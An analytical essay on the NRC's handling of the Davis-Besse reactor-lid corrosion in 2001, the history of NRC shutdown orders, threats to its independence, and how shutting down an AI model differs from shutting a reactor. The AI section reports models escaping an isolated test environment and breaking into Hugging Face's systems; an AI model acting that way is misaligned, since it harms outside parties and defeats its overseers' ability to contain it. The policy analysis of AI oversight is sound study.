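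GAO's consultants thought the NRC staff should have known that leaking coolant could badly corrode steel. As the coolant evaporates, the acid in the remaining liquid becomes more concentrated and more corrosive, so wet acid can remain under a dry white crust. In 1987 the manufacturer Westinghouse had reported tests in which boric acid corroded carbon steel at about 0.4 inches a month. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, had published similar work in 1998. An NRC official said the agency hadn't considered the institute's data because the institute had not formally "submitted" the report, a process for which the NRC charges a fee.

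In an internal memo of December 1994, the NRC had already concluded that a leaking nozzle could corrode the lid, but that the corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the lid's strength. The agency could reasonably treat this as a slow problem then, but by 2001 seven years had passed, and nobody appears to have consulted the memo when calculating the risk.

The consultants accepted that nobody had foreseen a hole of that size, and it would be unfair to expect NRC staff to have modelled one. But the staff could have allowed for the possibility of problems they had not modelled. If they had assumed a 1% chance of hidden damage bad enough to cause a break within about a year, that would have added 0.01 × 0.0027, or 2.7 in 100,000 a year, to their estimate, raising it by half. A 2% chance would have doubled it.

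The NRC did not calculate an uncertainty range either. Officials told the consultants they believed the result was accurate "to within a factor of 2 or 3", but gave no basis for this. The NRC's first estimate of nozzle failures was 13 times FirstEnergy's, mainly because the two disagreed about how far to trust the old inspections. The consultants concluded that a proper analysis would probably have shown a range so wide that the estimate's value was questionable. After workers found the hole, the NRC's advisory committee of outside nuclear experts repeatedly criticised the staff for the same omission.

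In the draft order, the staff wrote that the size and likelihood of cracks were too uncertain for them to conclude that the chance of failure was small enough. A week later they accepted the delay, and several officials told GAO that they had done so largely because of the risk estimate. Another official supported the delay but had ignored the estimate. One who favoured the order said the data were too poor to support any such estimate. Brian Sheron, who led the decision, told the consultants that he used the estimate as a "calibration point" and that it mattered only if it was extreme.

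### How great was the actual danger?

The hole clearly made the danger much greater than the NRC had estimated, but the agency took years to work out by how much. In early 2003 an internal NRC memo concluded that the damaged lid could have held twice the reactor's operating pressure and would have lasted at least another 12 months. A contractor for FirstEnergy calculated that the exposed lining could withstand even more, over 5,000 pounds per square inch, against an operating pressure of 2,185.

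Oak Ridge National Laboratory then ran pressure tests using a spare lid with a similar cavity cut into it. One test piece burst at 2,700 pounds per square inch and the other at 2,000, which is below the pressure at which Davis-Besse had been running. The NRC then lowered its estimate of how much longer the lid would have held, and in May 2004 put it at two to 13 months. When GAO published its report that month, the NRC still had no estimate of the chance of core damage that accounted for the corrosion.

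If a lid in that condition would fail about once a year, and a break leads to core damage 0.27% of the time, the core damage frequency in early 2002 was roughly 2.7 in 1,000 a year, or 50 times the NRC's estimate. The true figure may have been higher, because the 0.27% assumes a break the size of a nozzle and emergency pumps in good working order.

The NRC's decision should be judged on what its staff knew in November 2001, not on this figure. But the size of the error affects how much weight any regulator should give such an estimate when nobody has looked at the equipment.

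### The five safety principles

The risk estimate was only one part of the staff's assessment. Under the five principles in Regulatory Guide 1.174, the plant should meet current regulations, keep several independent layers of protection (defence in depth), keep adequate safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage, and monitor the equipment in question. The guide does not explain how to weigh the principles against each other or what to do when a plant fails some of them.

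NRC officials applied the principles to Davis-Besse several times and reached very different conclusions. The table compares the draft order, the NRC's later account of why it had accepted the delay, and a February 2003 report by its regional office, written after the hole was discovered.

| Principle | Draft order, November 2001 | Assessment of December 2002, as the NRC explained it in 2004 | Regional report, February 2003 |
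|---|---|---|---|
| Meets regulations | Met: FirstEnergy had done the required inspections | Met, for the same reason | Not met: the reactor had leaked for a long time |
| Defence in depth | Not met: those inspections could miss flaws that would breach a barrier | Met: all three barriers against a release were intact | Not met: poor maintenance had weakened the plant's protection |
| Safety margins | Not met: a nozzle might fail before anyone found a leak | Met: even the largest known cracks were far from causing a failure | Not met: only the thin lining was holding the pressure |
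| Small increase in risk | Not met: the risk might be high and was very uncertain | Met: the estimate was within the guide's limits | Not met |
| Monitoring | Not met: nobody could check the company's assumptions without an inspection | Not relevant to a decision lasting six weeks | Not met: nothing ensured that anyone would monitor the damage |

The regional office judged with hindsight, so its verdict is weak evidence about the quality of the original decision. The first two columns concern decisions that the NRC made about a week apart, and they are hard to reconcile. In the draft order, staff wrote that Davis-Besse was very probably leaking through its pressure boundary, one of the three barriers. When the NRC explained why it had accepted the delay, it described all three barriers as intact. Yet staff had received no new inspection results for the nozzles in the week between the draft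 order and that decision.

The compromise with FirstEnergy does not explain the change either. GAO found no analysis of how the company's promises would help the plant satisfy any of the principles. It also found that by the end of November the staff had begun to doubt whether the plant met even the first principle, though the NRC denied this.

The NRC's answer on safety margins is the most persuasive because it rests on measurements. The worst cracks at Oconee went less than halfway around the nozzle, and seven weeks of growth would not have brought similar cracks close to breaking. Its answer on monitoring is the least convincing. A short delay makes monitoring less important if the starting condition is known, but no one had established how long the cracks at Davis-Besse already were.

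### Did the NRC need proof of a leak?

NRC officials believed they needed direct proof of a leak to shut the reactor for breaching its licence. They did not think the evidence from other plants and a FirstEnergy manager's admission that a leak was likely were enough. Sheron thought the agency had no case under the licence's ban on leaks. Samuel Collins, the director who would have signed the order, told the Inspector General that it was legally difficult to write one without knowing for certain that there were cracks.

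The NRC was in what GAO called a "Catch-22". It needed proof to order a shutdown, but nobody could get that proof while the reactor was running, because leaks like those at Oconee were too small for a plant's instruments to detect.

The NRC objected that its lawyers had approved the draft order and that it had not dropped the order for lack of a legal basis. GAO accepted this and clarified that its criticism concerned proof of a licence violation. This matters because the staff had two possible grounds for a shutdown. One was the ban on leaks, which requires an operator to shut down within 36 hours of finding a leak but requires nothing if a leak goes undetected. The other was a lack of reasonable assurance of adequate protection, for which the NRC needed only a serious and well-founded doubt.

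On the second ground, NRC staff did not have to show that a nozzle was about to break, and the evidence looks sufficient. The regulation on immediately effective orders contrasts adequate evidence with "mere suspicion". Staff knew that every sister reactor had cracks, and they knew the cause. The company's own analysis implied leaks, and there was no complete inspection to counter this evidence.

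The NRC had suspected cracks since the summer and had let the reactor run, so FirstEnergy could reasonably have asked at a hearing why the matter had suddenly become urgent. The NRC's best answer would have been that the evidence had grown. Operators had found cracks at only a few plants when the NRC issued its bulletin in August, and they found them at several more that autumn.

Requiring direct proof also gives operators an incentive to inspect less carefully, because the regulator can act only on what they find. The owners of the six sister reactors had looked for cracks, found them and had to make repairs. Davis-Besse was the only one of the seven without a recent inspection of all its nozzles, and the lack of proof worked in FirstEnergy's favour.

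A reasonable assurance standard puts more of the burden of proof on the operator. This is risky because a regulator can doubt almost anything, and no operator can prove that its plant has no hidden faults. But the doubt at Davis-Besse was specific, and an established inspection could settle it within weeks. It seems sensible for a regulator to act without proof under those conditions.

### Would seven weeks have mattered?

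The NRC's best defence is that, based on what it knew, a short delay added little risk. The cracks workers eventually found were about as bad as its engineers had predicted. The agency also pointed out that a shutdown on 31 December would have uncovered the same corrosion. GAO criticised the NRC for setting an "unrealistically high standard of evidence", but did not necessarily question the decision to allow the delay, given how little the agency knew and that no accident followed.

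But the main value of an inspection was that it would have shown whether the NRC's estimate was right before the agency accepted any more of the risk. Instead, the NRC relied for seven more weeks on an estimate that its own staff had called too uncertain. An order would have forced FirstEnergy into a second outage. The consultants noted that nobody had presented an analysis comparing the costs and benefits.

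On balance, issuing the draft order would have been the better decision. The compromise was not reckless given the figures the staff had, and it would have been reasonable if the risk estimate had been reliable. But the NRC was wrong to let a weak estimate outweigh strong evidence that the reactor was leaking and that its inspections could not be trusted.

### Guidance on shutdowns since 2004

In 2004, GAO recommended that the NRC adopt shutdown guidance setting out the process, the safety factors to consider, the weight of each factor, and the standards for judging evidence. It also asked the agency to explain the uncertainties in its risk estimates to its decision-makers.

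The NRC refused to write this guidance. It replied that its existing rules were "robust" and covered the vast majority of situations, and that plants had shut down under them many times. In the rare case where the rules gave no clear answer, it said, its most senior managers would decide after consulting their experts. GAO answered that without clearer guidance, different staff could reach very different decisions on the same facts. An NRC executive had also told GAO that Davis-Besse was the first time the agency had used its risk-informed process for this kind of operational decision, and called it a "learning tool".

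The NRC then did much of what it had refused to do, releasing a procedure for urgent safety issues, known as LIC-504, in September 2005. The latest version appears to be Revision 5, *Integrated Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Process for Emergent Issues*, which took effect in March 2020. It lists GAO's two recommendations and says that LIC-504 responds to them together with LIC-106, a December 2003 procedure for issuing safety orders.

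Under LIC-504, staff first decide whether the NRC must act immediately, for example by ordering a shutdown, at the affected plant or similar ones. If not, they develop options for resolving the problem more slowly. The procedure must not delay an urgent shutdown, and managers can suspend it if one becomes necessary. The NRC has also used it for restarts. In 2013, staff used it to check whether restarting Fort Calhoun, a closed plant in Nebraska, before further analysis was complete would raise an immediate safety concern.

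Several of its instructions address faults in the Davis-Besse decision. Analysts must explain their main assumptions and uncertainties to the decision-maker, and staff must record the reasons for the decision. Managers must watch for common errors of judgment, such as giving too much weight to the first information they receive, favoring the status quo, and looking for evidence that supports what they already think.

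LIC-504 still uses the same five principles, without the fixed weights that GAO wanted. The NRC explained that the considerations in a case can differ so much that a formal method for combining them is hard to develop, so the procedure concentrates on making each one clear to the person deciding. This is reasonable, because a formula written after Davis-Besse might easily fail on the next unusual case. But two managers could still weigh the same evidence differently, as GAO had feared.

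The procedure does deal more directly with suspected violations. It covers cases where new information may show only a potential breach, and lets staff use a risk analysis to decide how quickly and firmly to respond. With that instruction in 2001, NRC staff would have had less reason to think they needed to see a leak at Davis-Besse before acting.

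## How often has the NRC ordered reactors shut, and has it been too slow or too ready?

The NRC has seldom ordered a running reactor to shut down. It clearly did so in March 1979, over an error in earthquake calculations, and again at Peach Bottom in 1987. Most long shutdowns began when the owner stopped the reactor, often under pressure from the agency. Millstone fits this pattern much better than Peach Bottom does. The NRC has more often been too slow to order shutdowns than too ready, and its slowness is one reason shutdowns have cost so much.

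### Was Peach Bottom the only one?

Three Mile Island Alert's *Background to the 1987 Shutdown at Peach Bottom* calls the order "the first and only occasion" on which the NRC shut a nuclear plant. GAO also wrote in 1997 that the agency had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once. But in 1987 GAO had counted five operating plants ordered shut in 25 years: Peach Bottom and four that the NRC stopped in 1979.

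The 1979 case started with the wrong valve weight on a manufacturer's drawing. When engineers at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania recalculated the stresses on the pipes around the valve, they got higher figures than the plant's safety analysis had, and the owner told the NRC in October 1978. The NRC's *Information Notice No. 79-06, Stress Analysis of Safety-Related Piping* (1979) traced the difference to a computer program that the engineering firm Stone & Webster had used. An earthquake shakes a pipe in several directions at once, and the program added the resulting loads with their signs, so opposing loads could cancel out. Loads of 3 and −4 units came to a load of only 1. The usual method takes the square root of the sum of the squares, which gives 5.

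NRC staff learned of the flaw on 8 March 1979. Over the next few days they reviewed early recalculations, which showed stress above the allowable limit in several Beaver Valley pipes. On 13 March the NRC ordered five reactors into cold shutdown within 48 hours: Beaver Valley 1, FitzPatrick in New York, Maine Yankee, and Surry 1 and 2 in Virginia. The orders took effect immediately and required the operators to show why the reactors should not stay shut until engineers had rechecked the piping and fixed any faults.

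No pipe had broken. Harold Denton, director of the NRC's reactor office, explained the decision in a letter to a Maine businessman who had telegraphed President Carter about it. He wrote that an earthquake strong enough to overstress the pipes might well occur during the plants' lifetimes, and that it could both cause a leak and disable the equipment needed to deal with one. The NRC thought it "prudent to assume" that the four reactors other than Beaver Valley had the same weakness, because Stone & Webster had used the same program for them. The agency was reluctant to act on this kind of inference from similar plants at Davis-Besse 22 years later.

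The five reactors were at four sites, which explains GAO's figure of four plants. At most four of the reactors were running, because Surry 2 had been shut down since 4 February for major repairs, according to *Walking a Nuclear Tightrope*, a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists (Lochbaum 2006).

The Three Mile Island accident, 15 days after the earthquake orders, led to more shutdown orders. Operators of other reactors by the same designer, Babcock & Wilcox, agreed to shut them down or keep them shut while making changes, and in May 1979 the NRC issued orders making those commitments binding. In July it ordered the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, already shut for refuelling, to stay shut until after a hearing. That reactor restarted in October 1985. After the accident, the NRC also issued orders that required improvements without a shutdown, such as its *Order Confirming Licensee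 Commitments on Post-TMI Related Issues* for a reactor at Browns Ferry in Alabama.

Five further orders are harder to classify. In July 1983 four commissioners ordered five reactors to shut within 30 days for inspection, after workers found cracked cooling pipes at 11 others, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel orders 5 A-reactors shut for faults in pipes*. An anonymous source quoted in The Press's *N-reactors must close* (1983) said the operators had refused repeated requests to shut down voluntarily.

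The NRC dropped the 30-day deadline. *Abnormal Occurrence Report to Congress for Third Quarter CY 1983* (Denton, 1983) recounts that NRC staff met the five operators in early August 1983. The operators offered earlier inspections, better leak detection, more reliable access to emergency cooling and extra staff training, a package similar to the one FirstEnergy offered at Davis-Besse in 2001. In late August the NRC issued orders confirming the new inspection dates. Browns Ferry 3 shut down on 7 September, but the outage at Pilgrim in Massachusetts did not begin until 10 December. Both reactors then needed more than a year of major repairs.

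Denton described these five orders in one place as confirming inspection schedules and in another as orders "to shut down and inspect", so a historian could count all of them as shutdown orders or none. GAO left them out of its list of shutdowns. It also recorded no enforcement orders for fiscal year 1983, apparently because it counted enforcement orders separately from the 500 to 600 orders, mostly about plant design, that the reactor office issued between 1981 and early 1987.

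### Fifty-one long outages

In the best count of long shutdowns, Lochbaum found 51 outages of a year or more between 1966 and 2006, at 41 of the 130 reactors that the NRC and its predecessor had licensed. In 36 of them, the owner had to correct many accumulated faults. Another 11 were for replacing or repairing a major component, and four followed serious damage, such as a fire. The 51 outages added up to about 135 years of lost running time.

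He sorted the outages by cause, not by who stopped the reactor, but comparing his list with GAO's shows roughly which ones began with an order. Of the reactors that GAO counted as ordered shut, only the two at Peach Bottom had an outage on his list that began with the order, and one of those was already down for refuelling. The other reactors stopped in 1979 were running again within a year. Counting the disputed 1983 orders would add Browns Ferry 3 and Pilgrim.

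Confirmatory action letters are far more common than shutdown orders. An NRC official told GAO that the agency had issued 150 to 200 of the letters from January 1981 to April 1987. In the long outages, though, the letters mostly governed the restart. The table groups some of the outages on Lochbaum's list by how they began, using his and GAO's accounts.

| What stopped the reactor | Examples |
|---|---|
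| A formal order | Peach Bottom 3 (1987) |
| The owner, after the NRC had voted for or drafted an order | Browns Ferry 3 and Pilgrim (1983), Davis-Besse (2002) |
| The owner, under less direct pressure | Browns Ferry 1 and 3 (1985), Sequoyah 1 and 2 (1985), Salem 1 and 2 (1995), Millstone 2 and 3 (1996) |
| An equipment failure | Davis-Besse and Rancho Seco (1985) |

Peach Bottom, Millstone and Davis-Besse are therefore not typical of how shutdowns begin, because two of the three involved a written shutdown order. They are more typical of what happens afterwards, since in nearly every case in the table the NRC kept the reactor shut until the owner satisfied the agency, however the outage began.

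### Why operators agree to stop

An NRC branch chief described the usual sequence to GAO. The agency first talks to the company. If the company won't fix the problem, the NRC can order it to show why the plant should not close, and companies have shut plants at that point, before the NRC took stronger action. Companies sometimes shut plants on no more than a rumour of what the NRC will do. Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts never reopened after its owner shut it "voluntarily" in October 1991, having heard what NRC staff were about to recommend to the commissioners, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Yankee Rowe and Reactor Vessel Safety*.

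Whether an operator stops a reactor voluntarily depends on how likely it thinks an order is. Suppose stopping voluntarily would cost it $20 million and an order would cost it $50 million, because the NRC would then control the repairs and the restart. Stopping voluntarily is the cheaper choice on average if the operator puts the chance of an order above 40%. Orders will therefore be rare if the regulator never carries out its threats, but also if it always does, because operators will stop first. This means we can't tell from the number of orders which kind of regulator the NRC has been. A better test is how long reactors kept running with known faults.

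Agreed shutdowns are quicker and spare both sides a hearing, but they have drawbacks for everyone else. Without an order, the NRC need not publish findings or say what evidence it thought sufficient, and local residents have no order to challenge. In 1983, newspaper readers learned only from an anonymous source that the operators had refused to shut down. Other operators also learn little about what the NRC will tolerate.

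### The case that the NRC acts late

In 1979 NRC inspectors recommended a third emergency feedwater pump at Davis-Besse. The owner agreed in 1984 but had not installed the pump by June 1985, when the reactor lost its main and emergency feedwater in a series of failures. The NRC later admitted to Congress that it had waited too long. GAO found a similar history at Rancho Seco in California, where most of the changes recommended in 1979 came only after a serious incident in December 1985.

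At a hearing in May 1986, a House subcommittee asked the commissioners what would count as an undue risk. James Asselstine said the NRC should have shut down Davis-Besse before the failures. Lando Zech, soon to be chairman, could not think of any incident at any plant in 1985 that posed such a risk.

Ten years later GAO found much the same pattern. The NRC wanted 43 faults corrected before the Salem reactors in New Jersey restarted, and 38 of them had existed while the reactors were running. In 1993 workers at Millstone tried about 30 times over 74 days to fix a leaking valve without stopping the reactor. The NRC's senior inspector there recommended a shutdown, but his regional managers overruled him. At the three plants GAO studied, the NRC often knew about faults for years. GAO chose those plants because senators were worried about them, so its findings don't show how the NRC treated an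 average operator.

The agency has also treated similar plants differently. From 1980 to 1986, the NRC gave Browns Ferry its lowest rating 52% of the time and Peach Bottom 20% of the time, yet it ordered only Peach Bottom shut. *Browns Ferry Unit 2*, a Union of Concerned Scientists case study, calls the NRC's decisions "nearly random". That is a little unfair, because Browns Ferry's owner had stopped all three reactors two years before the Peach Bottom order. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Nuclear Safety Report 2013* (2019) gives a better example. It lists six sites that the NRC closed over weak earthquake protection and contrasts them with Diablo Canyon in California, where the NRC let two reactors run with a similar problem.

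Financial pressure sometimes seems to have decided whether the NRC kept a reactor shut. San Onofre 1, also in California, was down for refuelling in August 1982 when the NRC ordered its owner to strengthen it against earthquakes before restarting it. In 1984 state regulators said they would stop including the reactor's costs in customers' rates unless it was running by the end of the year. The NRC then let it restart before the work was finished, although its own general counsel doubted that the decision would hold up in court, according to Lochbaum.

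### The case that shutdowns cost too much

Lochbaum put the lost revenue from the 51 outages at nearly $82 billion in 2005 dollars, or about $1.7 million for each day a reactor was shut. This overstates the loss to society, since he multiplied the missing electricity by its average price and did not subtract what owners saved by not producing it. In the 1990s the NRC estimated the cost at $249,000 to $310,000 a day in operating costs and replacement power, according to GAO. At those rates the same outages would have cost $12 billion to $15 billion, not counting repairs.

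The safety gain is much harder to find. Lochbaum, a severe critic of the agency, accepted that none of the conditions behind these outages had physically harmed the public. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979. *On The UCS Report* (2006), from the industry's NEI Nuclear Notes, answered his study by citing about 3,100 reactor-years of experience and quoted colleagues who called the study "backward-looking".

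The study's publicity said that long outages showed "no signs of stopping", which Atomic Insights' *Discussion about the UCS report about "unlearned lessons"* called glaringly wrong. Lochbaum's own dates support that criticism, since only one of the 51 outages, at Davis-Besse, began after 1997. But long outages had not quite disappeared. *No More Fukushimas; No More Fort Calhouns* (2015) describes a later one of more than a year at Fort Calhoun in Nebraska.

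Critics of regulation can also point to the 1979 orders. Devanney wrote in a blog post that they took 4.025 gigawatts of capacity offline, although this figure includes Surry 2, which was already shut. Other power stations had to replace the lost power, and many burned coal or oil. Pollution from those fuels does harm every day, whereas the earthquake the NRC feared was only a possibility.

The two sides disagree about whether shutdowns are wasteful, and the answer depends heavily on a risk estimate that may be badly wrong. As a rough calculation, assume that an accident that damages the core would cost $100 billion. At the NRC's daily rates, a shutdown then pays for itself only if the chance of such an accident is above about 1 in 1,000 a year. The agency's estimate of the added risk at Davis-Besse in 2001 was about one-twentieth of that, which made a shutdown poor value. But the reactor's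 lid had a hole in it, which probably put the chance above the threshold.

The lack of accidents is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reactors in the worst condition were often shut. Still, it suggests that back-up systems gave the NRC more time to act than its critics thought. But much of the cost of shutdowns came from waiting to order them. Repairing a few faults might take weeks, whereas an owner that had let hundreds accumulate needed two or three years. Shutting reactors earlier, and for less time, would often have been both safer and cheaper.

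### Acting quickly and well

In March 1982, Nine Mile Point 1 in New York was about to restart after brief maintenance when an NRC inspector noticed a water leak that the plant's workers had missed. The water was coming from a small crack in a pipe connected to the reactor vessel. The owner replaced the large cooling pipes, and the NRC had other operators look for similar cracks, tightening or relaxing its demands as results came in. Lochbaum called the NRC's performance "nothing less than outstanding". The inspections at other plants led to the orders of 1983.

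The NRC also did well at Turkey Point 3 in Florida. After a steam generator tube at Surry corroded unexpectedly fast and leaked in 1976, the agency let Turkey Point run for up to six months between inspections and changed the interval as it learned more. The reactor never needed a long precautionary shutdown, and the inspections kept evidence about its condition up to date.

Even the NRC's search for cracked nozzles in 2001 began well. Lochbaum (2016), in *Rapid Regulator Response*, praised the agency for ranking reactors by risk within about five months of the first discovery. The agency made its mistake later, at Davis-Besse.

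### The NRC's independence in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 President Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. In one of them, Executive Order 14300, he told the NRC to cut staff, approve reactors faster and rewrite many of its safety rules. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had spoken publicly about the agency's independence. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to a 2026 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica.

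The Energy Reorganization Act lets the president remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The White House told ProPublica that commissioners "can be fired just like any other appointee". In May 2025, in *Trump v. Wilcox*, the Supreme Court let Trump keep two officials of other agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals. In December 2025 it heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, on whether Congress may protect such officials from dismissal at all. The two remaining Democrats at the NRC told a Senate committee in September 2025 that they too might lose their jobs if they disagreed with the president.

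The NRC has lost many experienced people. ProPublica counted 443 departures and 57 arrivals between January 2025 and mid-February 2026, with heavy losses in the reactor safety teams. A White House office now reviews the agency's new rules for the first time. Seth Cohen, an Energy Department lawyer who helps oversee the rewriting of the rules, told colleagues to "assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do".

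The administration argues that the country needs far more electricity, partly for AI, and that a slow regulator is delaying it. American companies have completed only three new reactors in 25 years. Many NRC rules assume very large plants and don't suit small modern designs. Congress had already told the agency in 2024, with support from both parties, not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Brett Rampal, an energy consultant, told ProPublica that the NRC had been "frozen in time". These are good reasons to change how the NRC licenses new reactors, but much weaker reasons to let the White House influence safety decisions about existing ones.

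The commission still functions, and public objections can still change its decisions. By January 2026 it again had five members, three of them Republicans, with Ho Nieh as chairman. That month, after critical comments, it abandoned a plan to drop its rule on aircraft crashes, according to Nuclear News' *NRC updates* (2026).

None of this has taken away the NRC's legal power to shut a reactor, but it may make the agency less willing to use that power. An order usually starts when inspectors and engineers report a danger, and a senior official has to sign it against the wishes of a company that may have friends in government. One NRC official told ProPublica that colleagues now "think twice" before raising anything the industry or the White House might dislike. If operators come to see the NRC as less willing to order a shutdown, they will have less reason to shut down when it asks.

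## How does stopping an AI model differ from stopping a reactor?

An AI model is physically much easier to stop than a reactor, but a regulator would find it harder to decide when to stop it, which of its uses to stop, and when the developer can safely start it again. A reactor is one machine on one site, and its licence lists its operating limits. An AI model is a file of numbers, called weights, which its developer can copy, run on thousands of chips at once, or keep using privately after closing it to the public. American developers don't need a federal licence to train or run a model.

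### The case for an NRC for AI, and the case against

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2026) called for a new federal agency for AI and named the NRC first among his examples. He would give the agency five members, because a group deliberates more than a single head does. It could investigate, demand reports, fine companies and issue emergency orders against "imminent or catastrophic threats", probably with review by the courts. He was unsure whether it should also license developers.

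*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November, borrows other parts of nuclear regulation. Government agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, as the Energy Department does for nuclear facilities. Federal examiners would work inside the leading AI companies, much as the NRC's resident inspectors work at reactors. The proposal relies on examiners and penalties and does not include a power to shut models down.

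The main objection is that an AI regulator would not be independent, because the president could fire its head at will. The Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, and the law professor Stavros Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, concluded that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. Sunstein also thought Congress probably could not constitutionally make the agency independent. He suggested that the president might publicly promise to remove members only for good cause, though nobody could enforce the promise. The ruling also weakens the NRC as a model, because its commissioners' protection from dismissal is now in doubt.

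AI has put pressure on the NRC's independence in another way. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a study for the AI Now Institute, Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) argued that governments were loosening nuclear safety rules and weakening regulators partly to supply AI companies with electricity.

Gadinis would rather have an independent board write safety standards and auditors check that developers follow them, as in accounting. Others favour a body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026, reported that the industry and the administration might soon agree on such a body.

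The nuclear cases suggest that auditors are not enough without a regulator that can act on their findings. INPO, the industry's own inspectorate, put Peach Bottom in its lowest category but could not close it. The outside engineers at Millstone had much more influence because the NRC could refuse a restart if their findings did not satisfy it. Gadinis's own example supports this. The international accounting board became independent of the profession after the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to recognise its rules unless it did.

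### Permission to run

An NRC licence lets the agency demand sworn answers from the operator and order a shutdown by modifying the licence. Because a reactor may run only with the NRC's permission, the agency only had to withhold its consent at Millstone.

A regulator that can issue emergency orders but not licences could stop a model, but it would probably have to keep justifying the stop, because a developer that needs no permission may run its models until someone shows that it should not. The Commerce Department got two Anthropic models taken offline in June 2026 without a licensing system, but such interventions do not give the government a routine way to question developers or set conditions in advance.

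Some weaker duties already exist. According to Gadinis, California has required the largest developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has asked for more in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which urges governments to enact safety and security requirements and to strengthen the public bodies that test models before release.

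### Limits that somebody can measure

The limit on unexplained leaks at Davis-Besse was too loose to catch the leak that mattered, but the company and the NRC agreed on what the limit was and how to measure leakage against it.

AI companies set their own limits. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation group METR, found that nine companies had defined capability thresholds, levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. The policies differed, and most did not rely heavily on numerical tests.

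OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards even during development for a model that reaches its "Critical" threshold. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that threshold in cybersecurity. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, concluded that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI wrote the definition, ran the evaluations and announced the result itself. It deserves credit for reporting an inconvenient finding, but a regulator would want to know whether another company's tests would have put the same model below the threshold.

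A coolant leak means that a reactor is faulty, but a model can cross a capability threshold while working as its developer intended. The threshold indicates how much harm the model could do, much as the amount of fuel in a core does for a reactor. Before ordering a shutdown, a regulator would also need to judge whether the safeguards around the model were working, which is harder to quantify.

Nuclear regulators also began without good risk estimates. They were licensing power reactors well before 1969, when the engineer Chauncey Starr published the framework that Guerra and Khlaaf identified as the origin of modern risk analysis. The first major probabilistic risk assessment followed in 1975, but it left out several causes of accidents, including earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979. The lack of a common scale is therefore a poor reason to do without an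 AI regulator, though the regulator's early orders would have to rest mostly on judgement.

### What exactly would the order stop?

An order to shut down a reactor has a clear meaning, and the NRC could specify hot or cold shutdown, but an order to shut down an AI model could mean at least four things.

| What the developer must stop | What this would achieve | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
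| Training | The model gains no further abilities | Use of every existing version |
| Internal use | The developer's staff and automated agents lose the model | Public service, if the model is already on sale |
| Public access | Customers lose the model | Training and internal use |
| Keeping the weights | The developer cannot run the model again without a copy or new training | Use of any copy held elsewhere |

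An order against public access would not have covered the worst of OpenAI's incidents in 2026. In July, during an internal cybersecurity test, its models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Models that OpenAI's employees use before release can also reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code.

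An order against training or internal use would need careful definitions. Ben Lorica, who is sceptical of new AI regulation, asked in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) what a ban on AI that improves itself would prohibit. For example, an engineer might use a coding agent to speed up a training program, or let the agent run experiments and pick the best result. Lorica also asked who would decide that an internal model was safe enough to help build its successor. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), Klaassen and Frazier raised similar doubts about proposals for AI "kill switches", because it is unclear who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

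These problems are more about drafting than principle. An AI order could be as specific as the NRC's draft order for Davis-Besse, but only if the regulator knew which model versions existed and where they were running. A developer with no duty to report that information could withhold it.

### Copies and customers

A developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. If the weights are private, a shutdown order can stop every copy the developer controls, but not stolen copies. Even if every copy is stopped, other developers may soon offer models with the same abilities. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cybersecurity skills similar to those of the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

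If the danger comes from what a model enables people to do, stopping the model may therefore delay the danger by only a few months. That could still be valuable, since defenders can use the time to fix weaknesses. Reactors pose no comparable problem, as closing Davis-Besse did not make the same hazard more imminent anywhere else.

When a reactor stops, other power stations make up the electricity, and the owner bears much of the cost. A model's customers can often switch to a rival or an older version, but some will have built products around that model. Some customers may also use it to defend against cyberattacks. OpenAI argued in October 2026 that cyber defenders had a brief advantage while the strongest attacking abilities were not yet widely available. Shutting down a model they use might leave them worse off against attackers using open models.

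OpenAI has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument is fair when the danger is misuse, because a regulator could close a model to the public and leave it available to vetted defenders. It is much weaker when the model itself has been acting without instructions, because vetting customers does little to prevent that.

### Where an AI model is easier to stop

Once a developer stops the chips running a model, the model does nothing more on those chips. Its weights need no attention, unlike a reactor's fuel, which stays hot and must be cooled after shutdown. The weights do not deteriorate in storage, so the developer can restore service quickly if the alarm was false.

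A developer can also stop part of what a model does, such as by removing its internet access or its ability to run code, while leaving the rest of the service alone. Because every copy of a model has the same weights, one order can deal with a flaw in all of them. By contrast, in 1979 the NRC had to work out which of several different plants shared a fault in their earthquake calculations.

The largest advantage may be that AI testers can inspect a model without shutting it down. They can examine one copy while another serves customers, which would spare a regulator the NRC's "Catch-22" at Davis-Besse.

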